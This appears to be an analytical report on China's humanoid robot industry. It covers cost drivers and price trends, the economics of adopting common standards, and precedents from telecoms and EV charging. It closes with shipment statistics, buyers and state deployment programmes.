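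With margins like these, Unitree could cut prices without first cutting costs. The company said it lowered prices in 2025 to protect its market share as more rivals entered, according to Gasgoo. Other makers have less room to cut prices this way. KrASIA puts the overall gross margins of two listed Chinese rivals at about 30 percent for UBTech and about 43 percent for Dobot.

Prices at Leju, another Chinese maker, better reflect what happened to full-size robots. The average price of its Kuavo series fell nearly 26 percent, from about 414,000 yuan in 2024 to 308,000 in 2025. Leju attributed the fall mainly to Chinese-made core parts, a better structural design and closer work with suppliers. These are real cost savings, but they too came before the standard system.

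### What made the robots cheaper

Unitree's own explanation is that it makes its key parts itself. Li reports that the company develops and manufactures more than 90 percent of its core components, including motors, reducers and lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light. This is a share of core components, not of cost. According to the prospectus, Unitree assembles its robots and core components in-house, but it orders many of the smaller pieces from outside and outsources steps such as moulding, surface treatment and motor winding. In 2025 it bought 794 million yuan of materials, more than the 672 million yuan it cost to make everything it sold that year, as its inventory was growing. Machined, cast and plastic parts and fasteners made up 51 percent of the purchases, and electronic parts and electrical parts about 22 percent each.

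So Unitree buys a lot, but mostly parts that go inside its own joints and bodies. A standard for how a complete joint bolts onto a robot has little effect on the price of those parts. Unitree may therefore be close to the 5 percent case in the table above, although the 90 percent figure does not prove it. Robot standards also can't control some of its costs, such as memory and similar chips, whose prices rose sharply in 2026 according to the prospectus.

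Unitree shows that pooling works within one company. It sells more than ten products and reuses joints, structures, batteries and software across them. It sold more than 33,000 four-legged robots between 2023 and 2025, which gave it years of volume on related parts. The gross margin on those robots rose from 44 to 57 percent while their prices were falling, so costs must have fallen faster than prices. Wang Feng, the finance chief, credited better production methods and cheaper purchasing as volumes grew. Some of the change may come from a shift to simpler models, but it fits the learning curve well, and Unitree's private set of common parts was enough to produce it.

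Design mattered at least as much. Many humanoid makers use harmonic reducers, which are difficult to manufacture. Unitree chose a stronger motor with a simple planetary gearbox, in which small gears circle a central one. Knuhtsen and colleagues report that this kind of actuator can be up to 80 percent cheaper, partly because many factories already have the machines to cut its gears. By comparison, pooling ten orders saved 52 percent in the illustrative calculation. But the first G1 heated up so quickly that it could hold two or three kilograms with bent arms for only two or three minutes before it had to cool down. Unitree spent the next two years improving the motor.

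Other makers saved money by switching to Chinese suppliers. According to Gasgoo, an imported harmonic reducer typically costs 2,000 to 3,000 yuan and a Chinese one 800 to 1,500, so switching can save about half. The revised national standards for these gears may make switching easier by giving makers and suppliers the same tests, but Chinese reducers were already cheaper before the revision.

Guo Tao, a researcher at the Internet Economy Institute, a Chinese consultancy, gave Li three reasons for falling prices. Makers spread their research and equipment costs over more robots, Chinese suppliers have improved, and more than half of the core components can come from the supply chain for electric cars. The last reason is also a form of pooling, because a robot maker that designs a joint around a car industry bearing benefits from production volumes larger than any humanoid standard could create.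 China built about 31 million vehicles in 2024, about 41 percent of them electric or plug-in hybrid, according to Knuhtsen and colleagues.

Dong Kai, a technology director at CCID, a research institute under MIIT, said in mid-2026 that output had not yet risen enough to bring rapid cost reductions, though the parts cost of joint modules had already fallen by 30 to 40 percent. This figure is the most relevant to the standards because it concerns the component they are supposed to make cheaper. The fall came months before MIIT published the joint standard.

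Costs will probably keep falling whether or not makers adopt the standards. The data company GGII counted 14,400 Chinese humanoid shipments in 2025 and expected output of more than 100,000 in 2026. On the learning curve used above, a sevenfold rise in output would cut the cost of an actuator by almost half.

### Cheap robots and working robots

The cheapest humanoid robots in the news can't do much work. These prices are starting prices that makers offered or announced by August 2026, and those for Bumi and the K1 were limited-time offers.

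| Robot | Starting price (yuan) | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Noetix Bumi | 9,998 | 94 centimetres tall, for education and companionship |
| Unitree R1, dual-arm version | 26,900 | Small and light |
| Booster K1 | 29,900 | Entry-level machine for developers |
| Unitree G1 | 85,000 | Medium-sized, popular with researchers |
| Astribot T1 | 89,900 | Marketed for industrial use |
| ENGINEAI T800 | 180,000 | Full-size |
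| MATRIX-3 | 580,000 | Flagship with dexterous hands |

Noetix reached Bumi's 10,000-yuan price with light composite materials, its own key components and a thin profit margin, its founder told TMTPost (Zhang, 2025). Bumi weighs 12 kilograms, so it needs much smaller motors and a much smaller battery than a robot that lifts boxes. Another source in the article said that "the cost of robots entering factories and households has not actually decreased". Leju's figures suggest that this was an overstatement even in 2025, but Bumi's price is not a sign that factory robots will soon cost the same.

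Industrial humanoids in China cost 300,000 to 500,000 yuan on average, according to MERICS. It cites a Guotai Securities calculation that puts the threshold for commercial viability at 160,000 yuan, based on a worker who costs 80,000 yuan a year and a buyer who wants to recover the price within two years. The calculation appears to assume that one robot replaces one worker. MERICS also quotes UBTech's founder as saying that humanoids in Chinese factories are only half as efficient as people. At that rate, a robot working one shift would be viable only at 80,000 yuan or less, and it would need to work two shifts to justify 160,000. Repairs and supervision would lower the threshold further.

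Standards alone would not bring the average industrial robot down to this level. Even if the largest saving in the illustrative calculation, 26 percent, applied to the whole price instead of only the parts, a robot at the bottom of the MERICS range would still cost 222,000 yuan, and one at the top would cost 370,000. The T800's price is already closer to the threshold than these figures, and the T1's is well below it. For robots at those prices, whether they can do a worker's job is a harder question than price.

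### The cost of complying

Makers have to weigh these savings against the cost of meeting the standards, and neither MIIT nor the committee seems to have published an estimate of that cost. A company that already owns the tools for its own joints would have to buy new tools. A common connector strong enough for a large robot may be needlessly heavy on a small one. Each model also needs tests and paperwork, which cost about the same whether the maker sells forty robots or five thousand.

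Suppose, again only for illustration, that testing one model costs 500,000 yuan and that its parts cost 61,000 yuan, roughly the G1's estimated bill. A saving of 26 percent is worth about 16,000 yuan per robot, so the maker would recover the cost of testing after selling 32 robots. At about 39 robots a year, the average Chinese model would only just reach that number in its first year. A maker that saves only 5 percent would need to sell about 164 robots.

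The standards are voluntary, so a company that expects to lose money by following them can ignore them unless a customer requires them. This limits the damage from a badly designed standard, but it also limits the savings, which depend on how many makers adopt the standards.

Common tests should also save money eventually, since one trusted test could replace many trials by individual buyers. But until drafters finish the national test methods for complete robots, a maker may have to pay for a test against the new thresholds and then repeat much of it for each customer.

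## Do common standards speed development, or fix designs too early?

Common tests and data rules can probably speed up humanoid development at little risk. Common connectors might save more work, but they could also hold back designs that are still changing. The harm from standardizing a connector too early depends mostly on how hard it is to replace later. China replaced its first electric-car charging standards after about four years, when few cars used them, but had much more trouble replacing the next ones.

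### Where companies repeat each other's work

In its August editorial, Yicai complained that companies keep "reinventing the wheel" by starting from zero with every new robot. Committee officers had been more specific at the February meeting, giving touch sensors and training data as examples.

AgiBot's Peng Zhihui said an analysis of industrial work found that touch matters in nearly 80 percent of the tasks that people do well and traditional automation does badly, Xinhua reported. A worwho pushes a plug into a socket, for instance, can feel when it catches. Peng blamed the bottleneck on the lack of a standardised technical path for touch sensors.

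Xinhua's article does not explain how the tasks were counted, so the 80 percent figure is best treated as a company's estimate. The general point is plausible, since MERICS lists cable assembly and the insertion of small parts among the jobs Chinese humanoids struggle with. Peng's explanation is more doubtful, because touch sensors differ partly because engineers don't yet know which kind works best. Some measure a change in electrical resistance when pressed, and others use a tiny camera to film a soft fingertip from the inside.

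A standard could specify how every sensor reports force, position and time, so that software written for one robotic hand could work with another. That would save repeated work while leaving companies free to use different kinds of sensor. But if a "standardised path" means that everyone builds the same kind, the committee would be choosing one before it is clear which works best.

Deputy chair Jiang Lei called the shortage of data a critical challenge and said the key was "interconnectivity". Language models learn from text that people have already written, but robots need matching records of images, words, touch and movement, most of which somebody still has to produce. MERICS adds that companies find datasets hard to share because neither their software nor their hardware is standardised.

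Pooling data could help even if most of it transfers badly. Suppose ten companies each record 1,000 hours of robots at work, and an hour from another company's robot is only a tenth as useful as an hour from one's own, because the arms and hands differ. Each company would then have the equivalent of 1,900 hours, nearly twice what it recorded.

The training data standard that MIIT issued in November covers labelling and exchange, which removes one obstacle to sharing data, but it can't make companies share. AgiBot has built sites where robots generate data, and it may not want to share that data with competitors. Companies also disagree about which data they need. According to MERICS, Galbot prefers synthetic data and Unitree trains its robots for complex actions in simulation, while other developers are trying to use videos of people.

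Shared tests may speed development more than shared data would, and they don't require companies to give anything away. If two laboratories run the same task under the same rules, a team can see that a rival's method works better and abandon its own sooner. Teams may tune their robots to the test, but the drafters can change the tasks from time to time.

### What economists say about timing

In the 1970s two American management scholars, William Abernathy and James Utterback, described a model of how young industries mature. In Utterback's *Innovation and Industrial Evolution in Manufacturing Industries*, the model starts with a "fluid" phase, in which products vary widely, buyers and makers are unsure which qualities matter, and designs change often. Eventually most makers adopt a "dominant design". Competition then shifts towards price, factories install specialised machines, and even a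 small change to the product becomes expensive.

Settling on a design also has large benefits. MIT Technology Review's *The Evolution of Innovation* (2010) quotes the two scholars on the DC-3, a 1936 airliner. There was no major innovation in commercial aircraft after it until the jets of the 1950s, but refinements to its basic concept cut the operating cost per passenger-mile by a further 50 percent.

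Humanoid robots show features of two of Utterback's phases. Many competitors and fast-falling prices are signs of the "transitional" phase, which comes between the fluid and settled phases. The variety of designs and the lack of agreed performance measures are typical of the fluid phase, and MERICS describes a field developing quickly in many directions. Because there is no dominant design yet, a committee that standardizes a connector now is mostly predicting what that design will be.

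A small example shows how companies can get stuck with a poor prediction. Suppose two robot makers, A and B, both use an old hand connector when a better one becomes available. The figures are invented annual profits in millions of yuan, with A's first.

| | B keeps the old connector | B adopts the new one |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps the old connector | 6, 6 | 4, 2 |
| A adopts the new one | 2, 4 | 9, 9 |

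Both would earn more if both switched. But a maker that switches alone drops from 6 to 2, because few suppliers make hands for its new connector. If the two must decide at the same time, A should switch only if it thinks the chance of B switching is above four in nine, or about 44 percent. B faces the same calculation, so two cautious companies will not switch, an outcome economists call excess inertia.

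If B could see A switch and follow at once, the problem would disappear, since B would earn 9 by following and 4 by staying with the old connector. But B may own tools and stock for the old connector and take years to change. Over five years, A gains from going first only if B follows within about two years.

The two makers can also fail to agree on any connector. Suppose neither design is established and each company has designed its own. If both use A's, A earns 8 and B earns 6. If both use B's, the profits are reversed. If each keeps its own, each earns 3. Both would earn more by sharing either connector, but each wants the other to give way, so they may hold out for a long time.

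*Coordination Through Committees and Markets* (Farrell and Saloner, 1988) compares two ways companies can reach agreement. They can negotiate in a committee before any of them makes an irreversible choice, or one company can commit itself and hope the rest follow. A committee is often slow, but it lets companies discover a disagreement before they have paid for tools.

The invented figures also allow a rough comparison of settling early and waiting. Over ten years, a maker that adopts the old connector immediately earns 60. If the industry uses incompatible connectors for three years and then agrees on the better one, each maker earns 72, but if agreement takes six years, each earns only 54. Waiting is therefore more profitable if it leads to a better standard fairly soon and if companies would have been unable to switch from the old one later.

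The best-known case of such a trap is the typewriter keyboard, described in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (David, 1985). The QWERTY layout came out of attempts in the 1860s and 1870s to stop the metal bars that carried the letters from jamming. At the start of the 1880s, the United States had little more than 5,000 machines with this layout, and better mechanisms were already removing the need for it. But typists then learned to touch-type on QWERTY. Employers bought machines to suit them, new typists learned the layout that employers had, and retraining was expensive. Rival manufacturers could switch to QWERTY cheaply, so they did. David concluded that competition had driven the industry "prematurely into standardization on the wrong system".

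Other economists have disputed the evidence that a rival layout was faster, so QWERTY shows how a design can stick, but not necessarily that a bad one won. No committee chose QWERTY, and even if China had no humanoid standards, the industry could still get stuck with the joints or software of whichever company sold the most robots early on.

### Some standards restrict design much more than others

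The risk of fixing a design too early depends on what a standard covers.

| Kind of standard | What developers can still change | What they must redo if the standard proves wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Terms and grades | The whole robot | Documents and labels |
| Safety limits | Anything that keeps the robot within the limit | Settings, sometimes hardware |
| Test methods | Anything that can take the test | Test rigs and old results |
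| Data formats | Sensors and AI models, if the format has room for their data | Conversion software, and any recordings that lack the necessary readings |
| Connectors and protocols | The parts on either side of the connection | Tools, stock and designs at both companies |

A safety standard that limits a robot's speed near people lets engineers choose how to slow it down. A safety standard that required a particular kind of brake would be much more restrictive. Similarly, a test leaves the design of the hand open if it has the robot pick up an egg instead of counting its finger joints.

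Data formats are easier to correct than connectors because a program can usually translate old files into a new format, but it can't recover data that nobody recorded. If companies collect thousands of hours of data in a format without touch readings, and touch turns out to matter as much as Peng says, they will have to collect much of it again.

Connectors carry the greatest risk, particularly those for hands. A hand covered in touch sensors sends far more data than one that reports only the position of its fingers. A standard plug designed for today's simple hands could have too few wires, or too slow a protocol, for hands with touch sensors. Drafters can include spare capacity, but this adds weight and cost to every robot that doesn't need it. They could also standardise the bolts now and the data link later, once touch sensing is changing less, which would save some of the fitting work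 with less risk.

### "A floor, not a ceiling"

E Lei of the Beijing innovation centre has responded to criticism that China is setting national standards too early. He told Zhuo that traditional industries usually produce in quantity before adding standards. For humanoids, the authorities wanted leading companies and research institutes to guide the early stage. He said the standards give companies a direction that won't be wrong, without limiting the variety of technical routes. The thresholds are minimum requirements, which the drafters set after repeated discussions with leading makers, start-ups and users.

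This is convincing for most of the thresholds. These set minimum results, such as a walking speed or a rate of successful grasps, and any machine that achieves the result can conform. Most are low enough that a promising new design would probably meet them.

The claim about technical routes is weaker. The national series treats planning as a separate part with its own accuracy threshold. Some developers are training "vision-language-action" models, which take in camera images and instructions and produce movements directly. Such a model may have no separate planning stage for a laboratory to measure. Its developer could add one for the test, or test only the finished task, but the standard suits robots with separate modules better. According to the planning part's public notes, it had no foreign precedent to draw on, so its drafters had little outside experience to check it against.

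A standard can also set a floor for how fast a robot walks, but not for a connector, which either fits or doesn't. E himself said that interfaces, protocols and interconnection are a basic problem for the new standards to solve, and his argument about lower costs depends on them. His reply therefore hardly applies to the standards that could save the most money, and works best for those that save the least.

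All the humanoid standards issued so far are recommended, so a company with a better idea should be able to ignore them. China's charging standards for electric cars are recommended too, yet a carmaker can't sell a new model until MIIT has listed it. Huang (2022) reported in *Immortals fight, mortals suffer* that carmakers would not dare to use a new charging socket unless the ministry accepted it for that list. Humanoid makers don't seem to need similar approval. If China introduced such a requirement, or if public buyers demanded conformity, the standards would restrict designs much more than their legal status suggests.

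### The mobile standard that delayed 3G

TD-SCDMA was China's own standard for third-generation (3G) mobile networks. A research institute under the Ministry of Information Industry, a forerunner of MIIT, developed it by combining technology from Siemens with work by Chinese-American engineers. According to *Diminishing Returns to High-Tech Standards Wars* (Marukawa, 2014), the ministry promoted TD-SCDMA with a fund of 700 million yuan and reserved 155 megahertz of radio spectrum for it, compared with 180 for its two foreign rivals combined. The ministry also stopped operators from offering 3G with the rival standards until TD-SCDMA was ready. As a result, 3G service started in China only in 2009, eight years after W-CDMA, one of the rivals, was first used commercially elsewhere.

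China Mobile, the largest operator, wanted W-CDMA because it had much in common with the company's existing network, but the ministry made the company use TD-SCDMA. China Mobile had more than 70 percent of China's second-generation subscribers, but its share of 3G subscribers stayed at around 40 percent until the end of 2012, partly because few TD-SCDMA handsets were available. Caixin's *China Mobile's Dead End on the 3G Highway* (2014) put the company's total investment in the standard at an estimated 200 billion yuan.

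Yan and Li, in *Balancing Between 'De Facto' and 'De Jure' in Standard-setting Strategy*, nevertheless count TD-SCDMA as a success for a latecomer country. Their view has some merit, since TD-SCDMA had 192 million subscribers by the end of 2013, and 23 operators in 18 countries had already adopted its successor, TD-LTE. But Chinese phone users waited years for a service that other countries already had, so the case is clearly evidence against the idea that common standards speed development.

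The case resembles that of humanoids only in part. A phone needs a compatible network, whereas a humanoid can work alone in a factory whatever connectors it has inside. More importantly, most of the delay came from the ban on rivals, and MIIT has not stopped anyone from selling a humanoid with a different joint or hand. The closest parallel is the shortage of handsets, since robot makers will have little reason to adopt a standard wrist connector if few good hands fit it.

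Government coordination doesn't have to slow an industry this badly. European telecoms administrations decided in 1982 to create a common second-generation standard, GSM, and Marukawa reports that it had 75 percent of the world's second-generation subscribers by 2002. The United States let its operators choose and got several incompatible systems. One of them, CDMA, moved data better than GSM and used the radio spectrum more efficiently. Europe gained the larger market, but CDMA survived because other countries were free to try it.

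### The charging plug that China had to replace

Electric-car charging is a closer precedent, because it involved a physical connector in a young, fast-growing industry. A committee under China's energy administration began work in 2010 and had a framework of 26 standards by 2011, according to the official note to the 2015 list of charging standards. The first national charging standards also date from 2011. Blech notes in a paper on charging that the market's rapid growth made it difficult to settle on a single national standard.

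The 2011 standards did not make every car work with every charger. Gao Xiang, who ran public policy and charging for Tesla in China, said the old communication protocol was vague in many places and did not make clear what counted as compliance, Science and Technology Daily (2016) reported. Tesla took part in the revision, which defined many of the parameters exactly. The new standards took effect in January 2016. They were meant to improve compatibility, according to the IEA's *Recommended standards (GB/T) on charging systems*.

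So the first attempt was partly a failure, but China could correct it cheaply because the market was still small. Carmakers sold 379,000 electric and plug-in cars in China in 2015, and the country had only tens of thousands of public chargers, according to Huang. After the correction, the number of public and private chargers grew from 808,000 in January 2019 (Center on Global Energy Policy, *Electric Vehicle Charging in China and the United States*, 2019) to nearly 13 million at the end of 2024 (SlashGear, *Why China Is Far Ahead Of The US In Terms Of EVs*). A common plug must have made this growth easier, though subsidies and other policies also encouraged it.

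The 2015 plug then became a problem itself. Huang lists locks that often failed, a socket that a finger could reach into, and a loose fit that wore the parts down. The standard allowed at most 950 volts and 250 amps, or about 250 kilowatts, but the industry wanted about 380. Its drafters had also not planned for new functions.

Chinese engineers began research on a new charging plug, later named ChaoJi, in 2016. By 2022 the power industry's association was promoting ChaoJi, which needed an adapter to work with existing chargers, while the carmakers' standards committee was promoting an improved version of the old plug. Each body controlled some of the documents that a complete charging standard needs.

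Huang spoke to nearly ten people in the industry. All recognised ChaoJi's technical advantages, but most expected the old plug to win because China already had nearly 10 million cars that used it. This is excess inertia, much like that in the example of the two robot makers. The dispute also wasted development work. Some companies designed for both plugs, and others had ChaoJi models ready but had to go back to the older design. China approved three ChaoJi standards in September 2023, according to CHAdeMO, the association behind Japan's charging standard. That was seven years after the research began.

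Humanoid standards have some of the same weaknesses. The MIIT committee and the national subcommittee on AI are already drafting standards on the same subjects, as the two charging bodies did. Humanoid designs are also less settled than electric cars were in 2011. Engineers knew then what a charging plug had to do, but nobody is sure yet what a robot's hand will need to send to its arm.

Changing a connector disrupts users less with humanoids than with electric cars. Drivers share public chargers, so a new plug affects everyone who owns an old car. The connector between a robot's hand and wrist is inside one machine, so a maker can change it in the next model and keep some spare hands for existing customers without making anyone else's robot harder to use. Suppliers that have bought tools for the old connector have the most to lose from a change, and they will have more of these tools as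 production grows.

The charging case therefore supports revising early standards quickly more than it supports waiting to write them. The Standardization Law generally requires a review at least every five years, so the November standards for joints and hands would be due for review by late 2031. If Chinese makers build 100,000 humanoids in 2026 and double their output every year, they will have built about 700,000 by the end of 2028 and 6.3 million by the end of 2031. A mistake in the connector would therefore be far cheaper to correct at the end of 2028 than at the end of 2031.

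## Are humanoid robots reaching mass commercial use, and do the standards help?

Humanoid makers are shipping several times as many robots in 2026 as in 2025, but most still go to laboratories, schools, training centres and stages. Factories and warehouses received about 18 percent of the world's shipments in the first half of 2026. There is no clear public example of a customer buying a humanoid because it meets one of the new standards. State programmes and state buyers seem to explain much more of the growth than the standards do.

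### Counting the robots

The two most common figures for China in 2025 are for production and shipments. MERICS estimates that 12,800 robots were produced. *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push* (廖, 2026) cites a March report that put shipments at 14,400, or 84.7 percent of the world total, which implies about 17,000 robots worldwide. Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Installations Reach 16,000 Units in 2025* gives a slightly lower world figure, and the research group Omdia counted just over 13,000.

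Unitree's prospectus shows how much production, shipments and sales can differ within one company. In 2025 it built 5,716 humanoids, shipped 5,511 and booked sales of 5,215, which was 9 percent below production. Some customers had not yet formally accepted their robots at the end of the year.

The counts for the first half of 2026 are much further apart. Three market research firms published counts. Counterpoint Research's is in *Global Humanoid Robot Shipments Soar Nearly 300 Percent YoY in H1 2026* (2026), and *机构称中国机器人全球出货量占比超七成* (Hu Shujuan, 2026) compares those by IDC and Smart Analytics Global (SAG). Two Chinese industry groups published higher figures, which appear in *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) and *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units* (Tao and Zhang, 2026).

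| Who counted | What they counted | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| SAG | Shipments worldwide | About 19,100 |
| Counterpoint | Shipments worldwide | More than 22,000 |
| IDC | Shipments worldwide | Nearly 25,000 |
| Humanoid Robot Scene Application Alliance | Shipments by Chinese makers | More than 30,000 |
| China Humanoid Robotics and Embodied Intelligence Committee of 100 | Shipments from China | More than 40,000 |

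The highest figure is more than twice the lowest, a gap far too large for unsold stock to explain if other makers resemble Unitree. Different definitions may explain some of it, since a count that includes wheeled robots with arms will be larger than one limited to legged robots. 廖 notes that neither the March report nor the one with the 40,000 figure disclosed its method.

The 40,000 may also be a running total. *China expects humanoid robot production to exceed 100,000 units this year* reports that in October Wei Wei, who heads MIIT's science and technology department, said production had exceeded 40,000 "by the end of June". He gave no starting date, and in the same sentence he said China had developed more than 400 models, which must be a running total. Chinese makers' output or shipments in 2025 plus the research firms' figures for the first half of 2026 come to between 31,000 and 38,000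 robots. With a few thousand from earlier years, the total would be close to 40,000. If this guess is right, the Committee of 100 presented a total for several years as a half-year figure.

Forecasts for the whole year differ by a similar factor. MIIT expects China to produce more than 100,000 humanoids in 2026. Counterpoint counted more than 16,000 shipments worldwide in the third quarter and more than 38,000 in the first nine months, according to 东方财富网's *机构：今年Q3全球人形机器人出货突破1.6万台* (2026). To reach 100,000 for the year, fourth-quarter shipments would have to be about 62,000, nearly four times the third-quarter figure.

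Counterpoint itself expects a little over 50,000 worldwide. Global Times' *Morgan Stanley doubles China humanoid robot shipment forecast again* reports that the bank expects 50,000 in China, but counts only sales to outside customers. This excludes prototypes, trials before an order and robots that makers use themselves. MIIT's production figure could include all of these, but they would have to make up half of the year's output to explain the difference. It seems more likely that the ministry also counts more kinds of machine.

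China's share of the market depends on whether the figure refers to makers or customers. Koetsier's *Humanoid Robot Shipments Jump 432%, China Has 95% Market Share* (2026) and Hu both report IDC's data, but Koetsier puts China's share at 95 percent and Hu puts it at 77.9 percent. Apparently, the higher figure is the share of robots that Chinese companies made, and the lower one is the share that went to customers in China. TechNode's *Chinese Makers Accounted for More Than 97% of Global Humanoid Robot Shipments* (2026) reports that SAG puts the makers' share above 97 percent.

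### Who buys them

Counterpoint's breakdown by use is the most detailed. The numbers of robots below are its percentages applied to a total of 22,000.

| Use | Share of world shipments, first half of 2026 | Approximate number of robots |
|---|---|---|
| Entertainment, performance, research and data production | More than 60% | More than 13,000 |
| Service and guidance | 19% | 4,200 |
| Manufacturing | 13% | 2,900 |
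| Warehousing and logistics | 5% | 1,100 |

So at most about 4,000 robots went to factories and warehouses. The number doing regular paid work there must be smaller, because some of these robots are in trials and others may be idle. None of the research firms seems to publish a count of humanoids that work every day.

IDC found that research and education, performance, and government data-collection centres took 69 percent of shipments in the first half of 2026, down from 83.8 percent in 2025. Because total shipments also rose quickly, the number of robots going to other customers increased several-fold.

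Data-collection centres, or training grounds, are unusual customers because they buy robots to produce data. China had more than 70 such sites operating by the end of June and another 46 planned or under construction, according to TechNode (2026). Factory work is among the tasks at 86 percent of them, so a humanoid can do factory tasks all day without making goods for sale.

This demand may not last. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state research institute, warned in *具身智能训练场研究报告* (2026) that many training grounds duplicate each other's tasks, produce limited data and have no sustainable business model. If governments stop building training grounds, robot makers will lose a large group of customers that don't need the robots to do productive work.

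Robot performances have become a business, partly through rental. Counterpoint Research reports that AgiBot's small X2 is popular with Chinese companies that rent out robots for shows. Most of the growth in the third quarter came from places where robots serve the public, such as parks and shops. These are commercial customers, but a shop may want a humanoid mainly because people stop to look at it, and the novelty could wear off as humanoids become common in shopping centres.

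Some humanoid robots do commercial work. The Beijing company Galbot says its robots fetch medicines in nearly 100 pharmacies across more than ten cities, according to Xinhua's *IPO, athletic feats and mass deployment show China's robot momentum* (2026). AgiBot has placed groups of its G2 robots on production lines at Longcheer, an electronics manufacturer, and Joyson, which makes car parts. UBTech sold 1,079 full-size humanoids in 2025. Its Walker S robots have handled, sorted, assembled and inspected parts, though on trial production lines.

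### How well they work

The best-known measure of humanoids' work is the UBTech founder's remark that they are half as efficient as people. The measure is rough because it isn't tied to a specific task, and it is unclear whether "efficient" covers only speed or also mistakes and breakdowns. It may also be out of date, since the AI models that control robots are improving quickly. But the founder sells these machines and so had a strong incentive to give a higher number.

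MIIT's planning form for a state deployment programme gives a better idea of what a factory needs. The form's worked example describes the final test of a battery pack, in which a worker plugs in a connector carrying several hundred volts. The work exposes people to electric arcs, and conventional automation copes badly with the many types of battery. A humanoid would have to:

- recognise the connectors and sockets with at least 98 percent accuracy
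- position the plug to within half a millimetre and half a degree
- take no more than 15 seconds each time
- succeed at least 99 percent of the time

These are targets for an imagined project, not results, but they are useful to compare with the October national standard, which requires 90 percent success in grasping a rigid object. The form allows only a tenth as many failures for plugging in a connector, which is harder than picking something up.

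That difference determines whether the robot saves any labour. A robot that takes 15 seconds per attempt makes 1,920 attempts in an eight-hour shift. If a person needs two minutes to deal with each failure, a 99 percent success rate means about 19 failures and 38 minutes of work per shift, so one person could look after about twelve robots. At 90 percent, the 192 failures take 6.4 hours, so each robot needs an attendant for most of the shift.

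Public demonstrations are a poor guide to this kind of reliability. MERICS warned that makers often preprogramme or remotely control the robots in their videos. Xinhua reports that robots at the World Humanoid Robot Games in August 2026 did many events without remote control, which is clear progress. But a robot can look impressive by winning one race in ten attempts and still be useless on most production lines if it drops one part in ten.

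### How a standard could turn a trial into an order

A factory that wants a humanoid for the battery job first has to find out which robots can do it. To be 95 percent sure that a robot succeeds at least 99 percent of the time, the factory needs to see about 300 attempts in a row without a failure (0.99^299 is just under 0.05). At 15 seconds each, those attempts take an hour and a quarter. Bringing in the robot, training it on the factory's own plugs and fitting it into the line cost more, because they can take engineers much longer.

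A standard laboratory test can't replace that work, because the laboratory's plugs differ from the factory's. But the factory can use the results to decide which makers to invite. If it then tries two robots instead of five, it avoids three installations. Common results could also give small makers with good robots a chance against better-known rivals.

Tenders could have a stronger effect, since a recommended standard becomes binding on every bidder when a tender requires it. The intelligence grades issued in November would be the easiest to cite, because a tender can state the requirement briefly as "L3 or above".

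Employers also need evidence that a robot won't injure anyone, and insurers need a way to estimate how often it might, but neither has a long accident record to draw on. PICC, a large Chinese insurer, starts from claims on industrial and service robots, then adjusts for the humanoid's safety, its workplace and the cost of repairs. A recognised safety test would make the safety adjustment more reliable, and records kept under the lifecycle specification could help to settle claims. But PICC and its rival Ping An were already developing cover for humanoids in August 2026, so insurers do not have to wait for the standards.

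Rules for particular workplaces would settle questions that a general standard leaves open. Substation operators need to know how close a robot may come to live equipment, and hospital staff need to know how to disinfect one. China Daily reported that the committee plans to write such standards one setting at a time, using feedback from users and keeping pace with new products. This is sensible, but the rules will arrive only after some customers have bought robots and learned from them, so the standards will probably do less to increase early sales than those sales do to improve the standards.

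No publicly known tender, product certificate or insurance policy has cited one of the new humanoid standards so far. This is only weak evidence that buyers don't care, because many contracts never become public and, in early December, most of the standards were either less than three weeks old or not yet in force.

Work on safety, which probably matters most to employers, is further behind. In July the committee presented its research on a framework for safety standards, Yang reported. The framework is meant to cover a robot from development to retirement, so that risks can be identified and responsibility traced. Employers can't yet ask for a certificate based on it.

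The robot identity code is the only part of the standards work visibly linked to deployment. In a June notice, MIIT and the State-owned Assets Supervision and Administration Commission (SASAC), which oversees the largest state companies, called for better management of robots' "identity cards", according to Xinhua's *实景实训行动启动 人形机器人加速开启"作业模式"* (2026). They also encouraged work on insurance.

### The government as customer

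The June notice launched the largest programme to put humanoids to work. Ten provincial-level regions, including Beijing, Shanghai, Guangdong and Sichuan, must each find at least 20 real uses for them, and each central state-owned company must find at least 10, according to Trivium China's *Beijing turns SOEs into humanoid robot test beds* (2026). The work includes manufacturing, logistics, health care and emergency rescue.

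According to MIIT's explanation of the programme in China Electronics News (2026), a region or state company is supposed to open a real workplace for training. Robot makers, users and researchers then form a consortium around a job there and improve the robot's software and parts as it practises. Once a solution works, the partners install more copies at the site, then offer it to other sites and industries. The ministry calls this a move from "kung fu mode" to "work mode".

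Sources differ on the programme's target. Trivium gives it as 10,000 robots deployed by the end of 2026. Xinhua says the programme should help create the "capacity" for deployment on the scale of 10,000 units. Under Xinhua's wording, officials could declare success with far fewer robots at work.

By October companies were testing or using embodied AI products in more than 300 priority settings, including warehouses, restaurants, shops and household services. This exceeds the programme's aim of more than 100 high-value uses, although Wei did not say at his press conference how many robots were involved. The example in the planning form has ten robots at one site. At that size, 300 settings would have 3,000 robots in total, well short of 10,000.

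China Policy's *real-world training drive targets mass robot deployment* (2026) calls the programme a "state-led scale-up mechanism rather than another demonstration program". The description fits, since the quotas make provinces and state companies look for work that robots can do, even if they would not otherwise have bought any. Orders under the programme are weak evidence of private demand, because a manager with a quota of ten uses may accept a robot that a private factory would send back.

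Standards play a supporting role. MIIT lists their implementation under the fifth of the programme's six tasks, alongside lifecycle management, finance and staff training. Regions and companies that do well can expect favourable treatment in policy, standards and projects. Successful deployment may therefore give a company more influence over the standards, the reverse of the effect the experts predicted in March.

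State money also mattered before June. Morgan Stanley estimates that Chinese customers placed more than 2 billion yuan of humanoid orders in 2025, many of them from state-owned companies for power plants, data centres or entertainment (Chan, 2026, *China builds 85% of the world's humanoids robots for cheap at scale*). IDC attributes the market's growth in 2026 mainly to purchases and support by local governments, industrial parks and state companies, and to China's supply chain, which keeps lowering costs.

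Local governments subsidize both makers and buyers. Under policy measures from February 2026, Shanghai's Minhang district pays up to 30 percent of a company's spending on developing core parts, to a maximum of 30 million yuan, if the parts reach the market. It also covers up to 30 percent of computing costs for major embodied AI projects, and supports companies that buy robots from unrelated firms and adapt them. MERICS reports that some other local governments offer discounts on humanoids. A 30 percent discount would save a buyer more than pooled actuator orders, which might cut the parts bill by 26 percent in the best illustrative case.

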